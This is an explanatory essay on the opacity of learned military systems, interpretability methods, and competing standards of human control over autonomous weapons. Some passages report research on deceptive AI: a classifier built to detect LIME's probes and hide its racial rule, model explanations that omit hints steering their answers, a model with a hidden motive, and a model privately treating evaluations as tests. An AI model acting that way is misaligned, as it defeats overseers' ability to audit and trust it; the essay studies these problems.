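Burrell (2016), in *How the machine ‘thinks’*, distinguished three forms of opacity in systems such as spam filters and credit scoring. A company or state may keep a system secret, people may lack the training to read its code, or the way it learns and its scale may prevent even experts with full access from understanding it. An army can reduce secrecy by requiring the code and test data in its purchase contract, and it can train officers to read them, but neither step reduces the opacity that comes from learning and scale.

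Most modern learned systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units called neurons. A typical neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a fitted number, adds up the results and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the inputs, and the w's and b are parameters that training has adjusted. A radar image of 100 by 100 pixels supplies 10,000 inputs, so a first layer of 1,000 neurons has 10 million w's. Later layers combine those outputs in the same way. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but training adjusts the parameters only to improve the final answer, so the numbers computed along the way need not stand for anything recognisable, such as a wheel or a turret. In older air-defence software, by contrast, a person can explain the output by pointing to the hand-written rule that produced it.

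### Predicting a system without understanding it

In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, Arthur Holland Michel (2020), a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), treated predictability and understandability as separate requirements. The study examined the common view that a military AI system should do what people expect, and for reasons they can understand. *Mystery Machines*, UNIDIR's press release on the study, noted that diplomats used the words "predictability" and "understandability" without agreeing on what they meant or how to measure and enforce suitable levels of either.

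A system can be understandable without being predictable, and the reverse is also possible. Anyone can understand how pressure sets off a land mine, but nobody can predict who will step on it. Suppose, by contrast, that a ship's gun uses a neural network to tell missiles from seabirds on radar. After thousands of trials over open sea, the crew may predict the network's output very well, although no one can say which properties of the radar track it relies on.

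Understanding a system still helps people predict how it will behave in conditions they have not tested. An engineer who knew that a classifier relied on sandy backgrounds would expect it to make errors in a town before anyone flew it there. Article 36 goes further, arguing that people who cannot sufficiently understand a weapon cannot sufficiently predict it, and so cannot make decent legal judgements about it. The seabird example suggests that people can sometimes predict a system sufficiently without understanding it. Article 36's link between understanding and prediction is much more plausible for a weapon that will encounter scenes unlike those in its trials.

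### Who needs an explanation, and when

A tester needs an explanation before the weapon enters service, to learn what the system generally responds to and where that might go wrong. A single error matters to the tester mainly because it may help reveal other errors.

The legal reviewer also works before the weapon enters service. States that have joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), written after a US Cyber Command legal conference, asks whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. Good test results are some evidence that it can, because the rule of distinction concerns what the weapon strikes. But the reviewer must judge whether those results would hold in the intended use, which is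 difficult without knowing what produced them.

A commander has less time and usually needs to know only what the weapon is likely to mistake for a target and where it should not operate. According to *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, militaries tend to settle for this general understanding among operators. A person who must approve each target may also need to know, within seconds, why the system proposed it.

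After a strike, an investigator may need to know why a weapon hit a particular bus. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that black-box decisions can obscure human accountability. Article 36's *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* proposes a legal duty to make such systems explainable. This duty would rule out some designs and help both the lawyers who review weapons and the people who later judge their use.

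### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected a classifier's output. In the simplest version, software calculates how much the score for a label such as "launcher" would change if each pixel became slightly brighter:

importance of pixel i = |∂s/∂xᵢ|

where s is the score and xᵢ the brightness of the pixel. The method needs only one extra pass through the network, so it is cheap enough to run on every image.

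Heat maps have exposed faults in learned systems. Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues used them to study a classifier that seemed good at recognising horses. The maps highlighted a copyright tag in the corner of many of the horse photographs. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse.

But a convincing map may have little to do with the network. In a 2018 paper, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested this by replacing a trained network's parameters with random numbers, one layer after another, which destroyed what it had learned. A map that explained the network should have changed completely. Maps from the simple method above did change, but those from two popular refinements, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, still outlined the object much as before, even after the researchers had scrambled the higher layers. These methods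 were behaving largely like edge detectors, and people found the outlines persuasive because they could see the object in them.

Even an accurate map shows only which part of an image the network responded to, not why. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin published two maps of one photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence that it was a husky and the other the evidence that it was a flute. The maps looked almost the same, and both highlighted the dog's face. Similarly, a map that highlights a lorry does not show whether the network responded to a missile on the back or to the colour of the paint.

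Explanations may also fail to reveal faults that a tester does not already suspect. In 2022 Adebayo and colleagues trained classifiers to rely on misleading signals, then checked whether heat maps and two other kinds of explanation would reveal them. The explanations were ineffective when the user did not already know which signal to look for, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. The copyright tag was easy to spot because it was small, legible and plainly not part of a horse.

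### Simpler stand-ins

Another approach is to build a simple model that imitates the complicated one. LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, does this for one input at a time. It divides an image into patches, hides different combinations of them, and records the network's output for each altered image. It then fits a weighted sum

g = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ

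in which each z is 1 if a patch is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and altered images closest to the original count most. A patch with a large w contributed strongly to the label.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on a classifier they had deliberately spoiled by training it on pictures of wolves in snow and huskies without snow. They showed the classifier's results to 27 students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. This is encouraging for testers, although the fault was large, visible and of a kind the students could recognise.

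A manufacturer that wanted to hide how its system chooses targets could defeat LIME, which explains a system's decisions by testing it on altered inputs. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built a classifier that judged criminal defendants by race alone. Because LIME's altered inputs look different from real records, the researchers added a component that detected them and switched to a harmless rule. LIME's explanations then mostly pointed to that rule. A legal reviewer who receives explanations from the manufacturer would therefore need independent access to the system.

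Rudin objects to any use of a simple model to explain a complicated one. If the two always agreed, people could just use the simple model, and if they sometimes disagree, the explanations are sometimes wrong. She recommends that people making high-stakes decisions use models they can understand directly. This is easier when the input is a table of speeds and headings than when it is raw camera images, where learned systems have much of their advantage.

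### Features and circuits

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the steps of a network's calculation. They start with its activations, the numbers that its neurons produce for a given input. Most of this research now concerns large language models. The AI company Anthropic publishes its interpretability team's results on its *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where it writes of such models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

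Early studies found neurons that responded to apparently unrelated things. The most famous, in an image classifier, responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts, or "features", than it has neurons, so that the features overlap. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the usual remedy, a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It learns a long list of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, and rewrites each set of activations h as a sum of just a few of them:

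h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, with most of the f's equal to zero

People then look at the inputs that make each f large and give the feature a name, such as "ships" or "legal text".

A feature might be meaningful to people without affecting the network's output. To test this, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) switched off or doubled features in a small language model. Both changes made the model worse at predicting text, by more than chance would explain, which Anthropic called preliminary evidence that the network uses these features. The same update describes a study by Samuel Marks and colleagues, who traced groups of features, called circuits, through a language model with 70 million parameters. Human raters found the features much easier to interpret than neurons, and removing a few of them could wipe out the model's performance on a task.

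The method becomes harder to apply as models grow. In 2025 Anthropic traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, and reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it had tried. Explaining one strike in four would help an investigator, but it would not be enough for a legal reviewer to approve a weapon.

Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the field was wrong to adopt superposition as an explanation and that individual neurons are mostly legible. A 2023 automated study at OpenAI, which Cammarata started, had counted about 1.7 percent of one model's neurons as interpretable. With better tools and a newer model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative sides of neurons' outputs) have one main job. The essay also reports that ordinary improvements to the design of an old image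 classifier, with no change in its size or training data, made at least 99 percent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, up from almost none.

The image classifier result is more relevant to weapons that find targets by camera. However, Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and the 90 percent figure depends on what counts as one job. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) offers some independent support, finding that single neurons in language models generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. Even if every neuron had a clear label, one output could depend on thousands of them together, and somebody would still have to identify which combination made the difference.

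### A model's own account of its reasoning

Language models can explain their outputs in words, and many now write out their reasoning before they answer. These explanations are the easiest kind for a commander or investigator to read. An army could get them from a language model in a decision-support system, but not from a radar classifier that outputs only labels and scores.

Researchers test a model's explanations of its own answers by adding something to the prompt that could influence the answer, then checking whether the explanation mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong. Their written explanations gave other reasons for the answer and almost never mentioned the pattern.

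Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on models trained to reason at length, putting hints to the answers in the questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. The circuit-tracing study of Claude 3.5 Haiku showed more directly that a model's explanation can differ from its calculation. To add 36 and 59, the model ran two calculations in parallel, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. When asked how it got 95, it described the school method of carrying the one. The answer was right and the explanation sounded normal, so nobody could have found the error in the explanation by reading it.

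Written reasoning can still reveal a great deal, particularly on tasks too long for a model to complete without it. But it may be becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

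### Translating internal activity into text

The newest method turns a language model's activations directly into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, begin with two copies of the model under study. One copy receives a set of activations and writes a description. The other receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activations. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, on the reasoning that a description must contain the relevant information if the numbers can be recovered from it. The researchers score the result as

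fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared error from always guessing the mean)

so 0 is no better than guessing the mean and 1 is perfect. Their systems reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description can score well without being true, so the researchers also tested the descriptions in other ways. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". The description of its activations at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back to activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then often ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house", though the intervention worked only about half the time.

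The researchers also gave an automated auditor a model that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motive. The translations helped the auditor find the motive, but it still usually failed. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the research, reports that the auditor succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with the translations and less than 3 percent without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

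In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, 16 percent of the translations indicated that the model was treating the situation as a test, although it never wrote this. The figure was 26 percent on a standard set of programming problems and less than 1 percent in ordinary use. A system that can distinguish a test from real use may behave differently in the two, and test scores alone would not reveal the difference. Researchers cannot verify these percentages because they have no other direct record of what the model detected, but they found that more realistic tests lowered them.

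The main weakness is that the translations can contain invented details. One included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text the model had read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors usually fit the theme of the text, as when a passage about a dynasty produced the name of a king it did not mention. A plausible reason is that naming the wrong king still helps the second copy reconstruct activations about that dynasty. A reader can check an invented phrase against the original text, but cannot check a false statement about the model's reasoning that way.

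*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) points out that the rate of false claims about the text does not fall with more training. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that the translations became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but gained more unsupported details. Chen's alternative training method kept the gain in usefulness and slowed the increase in unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether translations could reveal hidden knowledge, a misleading hint or a fabricated answer. Every score improved early in training, but some worsened with long training. Their changes to the method, such as drawing on several layers of the network at once, raised the scores and reduced the false claims.

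In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had shifted from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Lindsey reports that a full explanation has proved difficult, but that translation into text works well enough that Anthropic bases some of its monitoring on it. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

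All this research concerns language models. The translation method needs one because both copies of the model must already be able to read or write, which a network that labels radar images cannot do. Makers of weapons that use such networks have to rely on heat maps, stand-in models and the study of neurons, or develop a new method.

### Do explanations improve people's decisions?

An accurate explanation is of little use if it doesn't reduce an operator's mistakes. Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this in 2021 with people who judged the tone of reviews or answered law-school admission questions, helped by an AI about as accurate as they were. People and AI together did better than either alone, but adding explanations to the AI's answer and confidence score brought no further improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

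Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, also in 2021, had about 3,800 participants in several experiments estimate the prices of New York flats with help from a model. Participants who saw a simple model with all its workings visible were better at predicting the model's estimates, but their own estimates were no better. They were also worse at noticing when the model had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

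In experiments by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues in 2023, people solved mazes with an AI's advice. Explanations helped them accept fewer wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the advice easy to check, for instance by drawing the path. Ease of checking may also explain the other results. People can see whether a drawn path crosses a wall, but an operator cannot tell from a highlighted patch on a lorry whether the lorry is carrying soldiers.

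None of these participants was choosing military targets, and most had more time than an air-defence crew would. The results are a reason to test an explanation on its intended users before an army counts it as a safeguard. An explanation that takes ten minutes to check may still be useful to a tester or investigator.

### Is proven reliability enough?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors should not insist on explanations from medical AI if careful studies have established that it is accurate. Doctors often use treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they prescribed lithium for mood disorders without knowing how it worked either. Plausible theories have also led doctors to use treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. If patients would do better with an unexplained system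 than with a less accurate one that people understand, demanding explanations would lead to avoidable deaths. A defender of autonomous weapons could similarly argue that demanding explanations would endanger civilians near a target if it meant using a less accurate weapon.

The argument is stronger because people are also poor at explaining their own choices. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers favoured the one on the far right. When asked why, they talked about quality, and nobody mentioned position. A soldier's account of why a car looked threatening may be no more accurate, yet armies employ soldiers without being able to inspect how their brains reach decisions.

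Soldiers are also opaque, but people know from experience how fear, tiredness or bad light affects judgement, and can guess when a soldier is likely to go wrong. They have no such experience with a classifier that mistakes a bus for a launcher because of the ground behind it. A court can also question a soldier and compare the answers with other evidence, and a soldier who expects to be questioned has a reason to take care.

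The more serious difficulty is that a study establishes reliability only for conditions like those it covered. London accepts this and wants each medical system validated for its particular use. A hospital can often do that, because next year's patients will mostly resemble this year's and doctors usually learn how they fared. An army may not know where its next war will be, its enemy will try to make the conditions different, and it may never learn what a munition struck. A record of success is therefore weak evidence about a place where nobody has tested the system. UNIDIR's announcement of a later report on data and autonomous systems quoted Holland Michel as saying that these systems' "failure modes are wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unforeseeable" is too strong, since a good tester can find some errors in advance.

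London's argument is therefore persuasive for the ship's gun. But for a weapon hunting vehicles near a town, an army has neither the test record London asks for nor an explanation good enough to replace it. The army can restrict the weapon to places and targets for which it has a record, or keep testing.

Reliability figures also cannot explain a particular mistake, such as why a munition that identifies launchers correctly 99 times in 100 struck a bus. To look for the cause, investigators need the sensor recording, which the munition must have saved or transmitted. If the maker also kept the exact version of the software, they can run the same image through it again and change one thing at a time. They can remove the luggage rack, replace the background or turn the bus around, and see when the label changes. They might then find out what made the network treat the bus as a launcher, though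 they would not learn everything about how it works.

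## What would human control of a weapon consist of?

People control an autonomous weapon to the extent that they can foresee what it will strike, limit its targets and when and where it operates, stop it if circumstances change, and answer for the result. They can do much of this without steering the weapon, but an operator who approves every shot without thinking does very little of it. Governments and campaigners have argued mainly over three phrases for the human role: "meaningful human control", "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "context-appropriate human judgement and control". No treaty on autonomous weapons exists to give these phrases legal force, and a UN conference in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

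### Meaningful human control

The British campaign group Article 36 (2013) proposed the first phrase in a paper on UK policy. Britain's government had promised that people would always control the operation of weapons. But a 2011 doctrine note from its defence ministry described an aircraft that attacks based on its own sensors, without human approval, as "only a small technical step" away and potentially legal. Article 36 wanted to specify what the promised control would involve.

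Its standard has three requirements. The operator and the planners must have information about the target area, why the system proposed a particular object as a target, the mission's purpose, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects in that area. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Setting the parameters of a mission is not enough, because somebody does that for every autonomous weapon.

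The requirements apply to each individual attack. One attack may include several objects, but Article 36 holds that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out several attacks that each need timely consideration. Article 36 (2016) later explained that this is because the law of armed conflict requires people to make legal judgements about each attack. If armies used "an attack" to mean a whole operation, a commander could approve a broad plan as lawful even though it contained unlawful strikes.

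The standard leaves open how much the commander must know and how large an attack may be. Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that strikes the individual vehicles of an enemy group. Such an attack might be reasonable if the group is in a bounded area that the commander knows about. As the vehicles spread out, the commander understands less about what surrounds each one. Article 36 does not say at what point a legal judgement becomes unreasonable, and presents the phrase as a way to start that discussion.

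### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The Pentagon's directive requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a US paper for the UN talks, explains what this involves. Operators must have training in what the system can and cannot do in realistic conditions. Its controls must be easy for them to understand, show the system's status and give clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The commander who uses the weapon must make the legal judgements about distinction and proportionality. How much further human involvement is appropriate depends on the weapon, the setting and the function. Less involvement is sometimes better, as when a ship's gun shoots down missiles faster than a gunner could.

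The United States prefers "judgment" to "control" because it thinks people can have either one without the other. An operator might control every aspect of a weapon but approve its recommendations by reflex, and so exercise hardly any judgment. Taking control away from a person can also serve that person's intentions. The US Air Force has a system that takes over an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed. The paper also argues that existing weapons treaties aim to protect civilians and treat control as at most a means to that end, and that control systems differ so much between weapons that a common standard would be of limited use and might soon be obsolete.

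The United States and Article 36 agree that an operator who presses a fire button reflexively, "without cognitive clarity or awareness" in Article 36's words, does not have control in a substantive sense. They disagree about whether every attack must meet some international minimum.

Instead of a minimum, the United States offers a test of intention, under which force should do what commanders and operators intend. A strike on an authorised target can fail this test if, for instance, the two sides have agreed a ceasefire since the authorisation. The directive therefore requires a weapon to complete its engagement in a time consistent with its users' intentions, or else to stop or ask for further input. The test includes no rule for who decides what level of judgement is appropriate. In practice American officials decide, partly through reviews before a new kind of weapon enters service, and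 outsiders have no fixed level to compare their decision with.

### Context-appropriate human judgement and control

In 2025 Robert in den Bosch, the chair of the UN talks, circulated a background paper on a phrase that combines both nouns. Varella's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* (2025) describes the discussion that followed in May. The chair asked whether people always need direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages targets, or can sometimes exercise control earlier and less directly. He also asked which features of the context should determine how much control people exercise and when.

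Britain explained that this standard requires people to be able to make informed judgements about using the weapon and to control its effects, and that both require taking the context into account. Ireland listed some relevant factors, including whether civilians are present, how hard the targets are to distinguish, and how predictably the system behaves. A weapon might need less direct control on the open sea than in a town.

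Delegations understood "judgement" and "control" differently. Australia took judgement to mean commanders' decision to use a particular weapon in a particular operation, and control to mean the measures that determine the weapon's effects, from design and testing to the limits on a mission. South Africa also treated judgement as the higher-level decision, but took control to mean direct engagement with the weapon throughout the targeting process. An army could therefore complete its control before launch under Australia's definition but not under South Africa's. Australia, Brazil, France and Germany said that the law does not always require direct control, while Austria said that control is always needed during both development and engagement.

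Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, objected that the argument from context can also support the opposite conclusion, because a weapon that is acceptable only in empty places may still spread to armies that use it in towns. Its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) adds that the substance of the standard matters more than its name, and that the draft UN text required human control without making clear that weapons lacking it are prohibited.

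### The parts of control

All three phrases cover several abilities, and a user can have some without the others. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, reduces them to two general requirements. The user must have reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects in the place where it will operate, and must exercise judgement and intent in each attack.

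How certain a user can be about a weapon's effects depends on the setting as well as the weapon, because a learned classifier's error rate changes with the scene. The user therefore needs to know the target profile, what else in the area might match it, and what the warhead will do. A heavy blast endangers everyone in the street, while a narrow projectile may damage little besides the vehicle it hits. Different people may hold parts of this information, but someone has to combine them before the launch.

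Limiting the type of target makes errors less likely. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. To show the risk of targeting other objects, it gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers, which would still match the target profile after they left. Earlier UN drafts contained the restriction, but the July 2026 draft did not.

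Limits on area and time keep the user's information from going out of date. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) points out that control over a projectile depends on how long it takes to have an effect and what might change in the meantime. A shell lands within a minute or two, but a loitering munition may strike half an hour after launch. Vehicles enter and leave the area during that time, and the commander's aims may change. A larger area also reduces control if the surroundings are equally complex, though a commander may understand a hundred square kilometres of sea better than one square kilometre of a city.

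The number of strikes matters because each one changes the scene. After the first explosion, people may run towards the wreck to help the wounded, making the information that justified the launch out of date. The UN draft of July 2024 included a limit on the number of engagements. Article 36 welcomed this limit in its *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024).

An off-switch gives control only if somebody has time to use it. Suppose a munition dives ten seconds after selecting a target, and a command takes four seconds to reach it. The operator then has six seconds to notice a mistake and respond. Boulanin and colleagues report that such delays can range from milliseconds to minutes. They also cite a staffing formula from the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke:

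people needed = vehicles + payloads + 1

The extra person is a safety officer, so even one munition with one payload would need three people. Few armies would accept three people per munition for a swarm.

Finally, somebody must be answerable for the attack. Article 36 extends this responsibility beyond the commander to the people who produce and maintain the weapon and those who supply information about the target area. A commander who relied on a false test report would share the blame with whoever wrote it, or might not be blamed at all.

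### Control by design, at launch and during the attack

Engineers and officials exercise control through a weapon's design. They choose the sensors and target profile, and can build in a geographical boundary or a self-destruct timer. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) notes that legal reviewers can also approve a weapon with restrictions, which the armed forces then put into their training and rules of engagement. But nobody at this stage knows which road the weapon will fly over or how busy that road will be.

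At launch, the commander can use current information to choose the area, the duration and the kind of target. The commander may also be able to change the setting, for example by putting up barriers, warning civilians or declaring an exclusion zone at sea. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes giving weapons directives in advance for actions too fast for anyone to control as they happen. Human Rights Watch told the UN talks that people should exercise control at the time of attack, rather than long before it, because the balance between civilian harm and military advantage can change quickly. This objection is stronger the earlier a directive is written, because a directive written a month before launch is less likely to fit the situation than one written a minute before.

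During the attack, an operator may be able to approve a target, veto it or call the weapon back. This is the only stage at which a person can respond to something nobody foresaw, such as a bus stopping beside a tank. It is also the stage at which an enemy can most easily remove human control, by jamming the radio link. An operator may also approve targets too quickly to assess them. Boulanin and colleagues regard a system used this way as an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one.

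Boulanin and colleagues conclude that in most situations an army needs a combination of limits on the weapon, measures affecting the environment, and supervision. If jamming is likely to disrupt supervision, for instance, the commander should compensate with a narrower target profile and a shorter flight. They also argue that control at earlier stages cannot replace judgement at the point of use. A commander cannot learn from earlier testing, for example, whether refugees have started using the road this morning.

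### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more general account of meaningful human control in 2018. They adapted it from a theory of responsibility by John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who held that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. A driver who would stop for a child in the road has this kind of control over the car, but a driver having a seizure does not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the idea to systems of people and machines, and set two conditions for meaningful human control.

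*Meaningful human control* (2021) restates the tracking condition as a requirement that the combined system respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Suppose a commander would have good reason to cancel a strike if an ambulance pulled up beside the target. If the munition would dive anyway and nobody could stop it, the system does not track that reason. The munition itself need not recognise ambulances, because an operator watching the video could call off the strike. The condition could also be met by using the munition only where no ambulance could be.

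The tracing condition requires the system's actions to lead back to at least one person who designed or operates it, understands what it can do, and is in a position to accept moral responsibility for it. According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), the account is meant for systems that involve many people, only some of whom need to meet the condition.

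Together the conditions are meant to prevent the responsibility gap that Matthias and Sparrow described. They must be met before anyone uses the weapon, so that an army does not have to look afterwards for someone to blame among people who had no control. Under the "blank check" proposal, by contrast, a person accepts responsibility without having control. Sparrow's aircraft, which bombs surrendering soldiers for reasons of its own, would fail the tracking condition, so the army should not have deployed it. Anyone who deployed it knowing that it failed the condition would be to blame. If nobody could have known, some of the gap would remain.

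Critics have asked whose reasons the system should track. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) observes that tracking is not value-neutral. A weapon that carried out a commander's wish to kill prisoners would be tracking that commander's reasons. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) discusses one possible answer, that the system must respond to the reasons people ought to have and not merely the reasons they act on. This excludes the commander's wish, but engineers then need an agreed account of what people ought to do, and the law of armed conflict supplies part of it.

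A system can also track an immediate instruction but not the wider purpose behind it. For example, an operator tells a munition to destroy armoured vehicles, and it destroys one on a bridge. The wreck blocks the bridge, which the operator's superior wanted kept clear so that civilians could leave.

Tracing becomes difficult when knowledge is divided. The engineer may understand the classifier and the commander may understand the road, but nobody understands how the classifier will behave on that road. Opaque learned systems make this worse, because even the engineer only partly understands them. Engineers also can't test the conditions directly, since responsiveness to moral reasons is much harder to measure than a failure rate. *Meaningful human control* notes that the account does not specify general properties that a designer could build into a system to satisfy the conditions.

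### One mission under the three standards

Suppose an army launches a loitering munition to search 20 square kilometres for 30 minutes and dive on the first armoured vehicle it finds. The area is a rectangle five kilometres long and four wide. A road runs the length of it, carrying 120 civilian vehicles an hour at 60 kilometres an hour. About 10 civilian vehicles are on the road when the search begins and another 60 enter during the half hour, so the munition could encounter 70. If it mistakes a share a of civilian vehicles for armoured ones, and its errors are independent, then

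chance of at least one mistake among n vehicles = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1 percent, the chance of a mistaken strike is about 50 percent, assuming that the munition examines every vehicle and does not find a real target first. None of the three standards would plausibly allow this. The commander could not be reasonably certain of the effects, and could hardly say that the army intended to strike a family car.

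With a much better classifier that misidentifies only one civilian vehicle in 10,000, the chance falls to about 0.7 percent, and the standards begin to diverge. The strike could meet the American standard if the army has tested the munition in similar traffic, the operators know its limits, and the commander has judged the expected civilian harm acceptable. It probably could not meet the standard of meaningful human control, because the commander does not know which vehicle the munition will strike or whether a bus will be passing at that moment, and nobody reconsiders the strike after launch. An armoured ambulance, which the law protects, might also match the profile. Under the context-appropriate standard, a tank is a relatively safe kind of target, but a road full of civilians calls for more direct control. States disagree about whether limits set before launch would be enough.

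The table shows how each standard, on its most natural reading, applies to several versions of the mission. The munition has the better classifier unless the table gives another error rate.

| Version of the mission | Chance of a mistake | Meaningful human control | Appropriate human judgment | Context-appropriate judgement and control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km², 30 minutes, error rate of 1% | 50% | Not met | Not met | Not met |
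| 20 km², 30 minutes | 0.7% | Probably not met | Can be met | Disputed |
| 20 km², 3 hours | 3.6% | Not met | Doubtful | Probably not met |
| Road excluded, 30 minutes, known group of tanks | Near zero | Arguably met | Met | Probably met |
| 20 km², 30 minutes, military lorries, error rate of 10% | Over 99.9% | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| 20 km², 30 minutes, operator approves the target on live video | 0.7% before approval | Met if the operator is well informed | Met if the operator really judges | Met if there is time to judge |

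Extending the search to three hours raises the number of civilian vehicles to 370. The longer flight also gives the commander's information more time to become outdated, so the calculated risk of 3.6 percent is too low. For example, traffic might double if a nearby town comes under fire.

The shape of the search area matters more here than its size. Excluding a strip 250 metres wide on each side of the road removes only 2.5 of the 20 square kilometres but nearly all the civilian traffic. Shrinking the area to a five-kilometre strip along the road would make it much smaller but leave every civilian vehicle inside. If the commander enlarged the area to include a town that nobody had observed, all three standards would be very hard to meet without an operator watching.

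Changing the target to military lorries has the largest effect, because many civilian lorries look like them. Changing it to air-defence radars would nearly eliminate mistaken matches, since cars do not emit such signals. The commander would still have to consider who might be standing near the radar. In the table's last version, the munition cannot attack until the operator approves the target, so it is no longer an autonomous weapon.

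### Are the standards too vague to apply?

A soldier needs to know before launching a weapon whether the launch is permitted, and a court needs to be able to decide afterwards whether it was. Two honest lawyers could accept every fact about the 20-square-kilometre mission, apply the same standard and reach opposite answers. A dishonest government could approve any weapon by saying that the original programming provides enough human control. In the UN discussion of 2025, Russia called the context-appropriate wording subjective, and the United States said that joining judgement and control in one phrase left even more room for different interpretations. Australia has called "meaningful human control" vague and "subject to differing interpretations", though it accepts the context-appropriate wording as a compromise.

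Article 36 replies that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until states say what the word requires. The law of armed conflict also already relies on terms such as "excessive" harm and "feasible" precautions. This reply is good but incomplete, because lawyers have decades of military manuals and some court judgements to help them interpret those older terms, but much less to help them decide how many square kilometres are too many.

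States could supply more detail. South Korea suggested a footnote or a one-page explanation, and Austria suggested an annex of good practices. Article 36 describes the general phrase as shorthand for specific obligations, such as limits on area and duration. The United States responds that states should then write down those obligations and leave out the phrase. But it also argues that technology changes too fast for detailed international standards to last. If so, a general phrase is useful for weapons nobody has yet imagined. The American standard is also deliberately flexible, so the vagueness of the other two is no reason to prefer it.

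### Can human control make a weapon less accurate?

*Machine Learning Weapons* (2020) argues that human control may become unnecessary for compliance with the law of armed conflict, or even harmful to it. If a machine identifies targets better than people do, a person who interferes with it may introduce errors. The argument is strongest for missile defence at sea, where a crew that hesitates may lose its ship.

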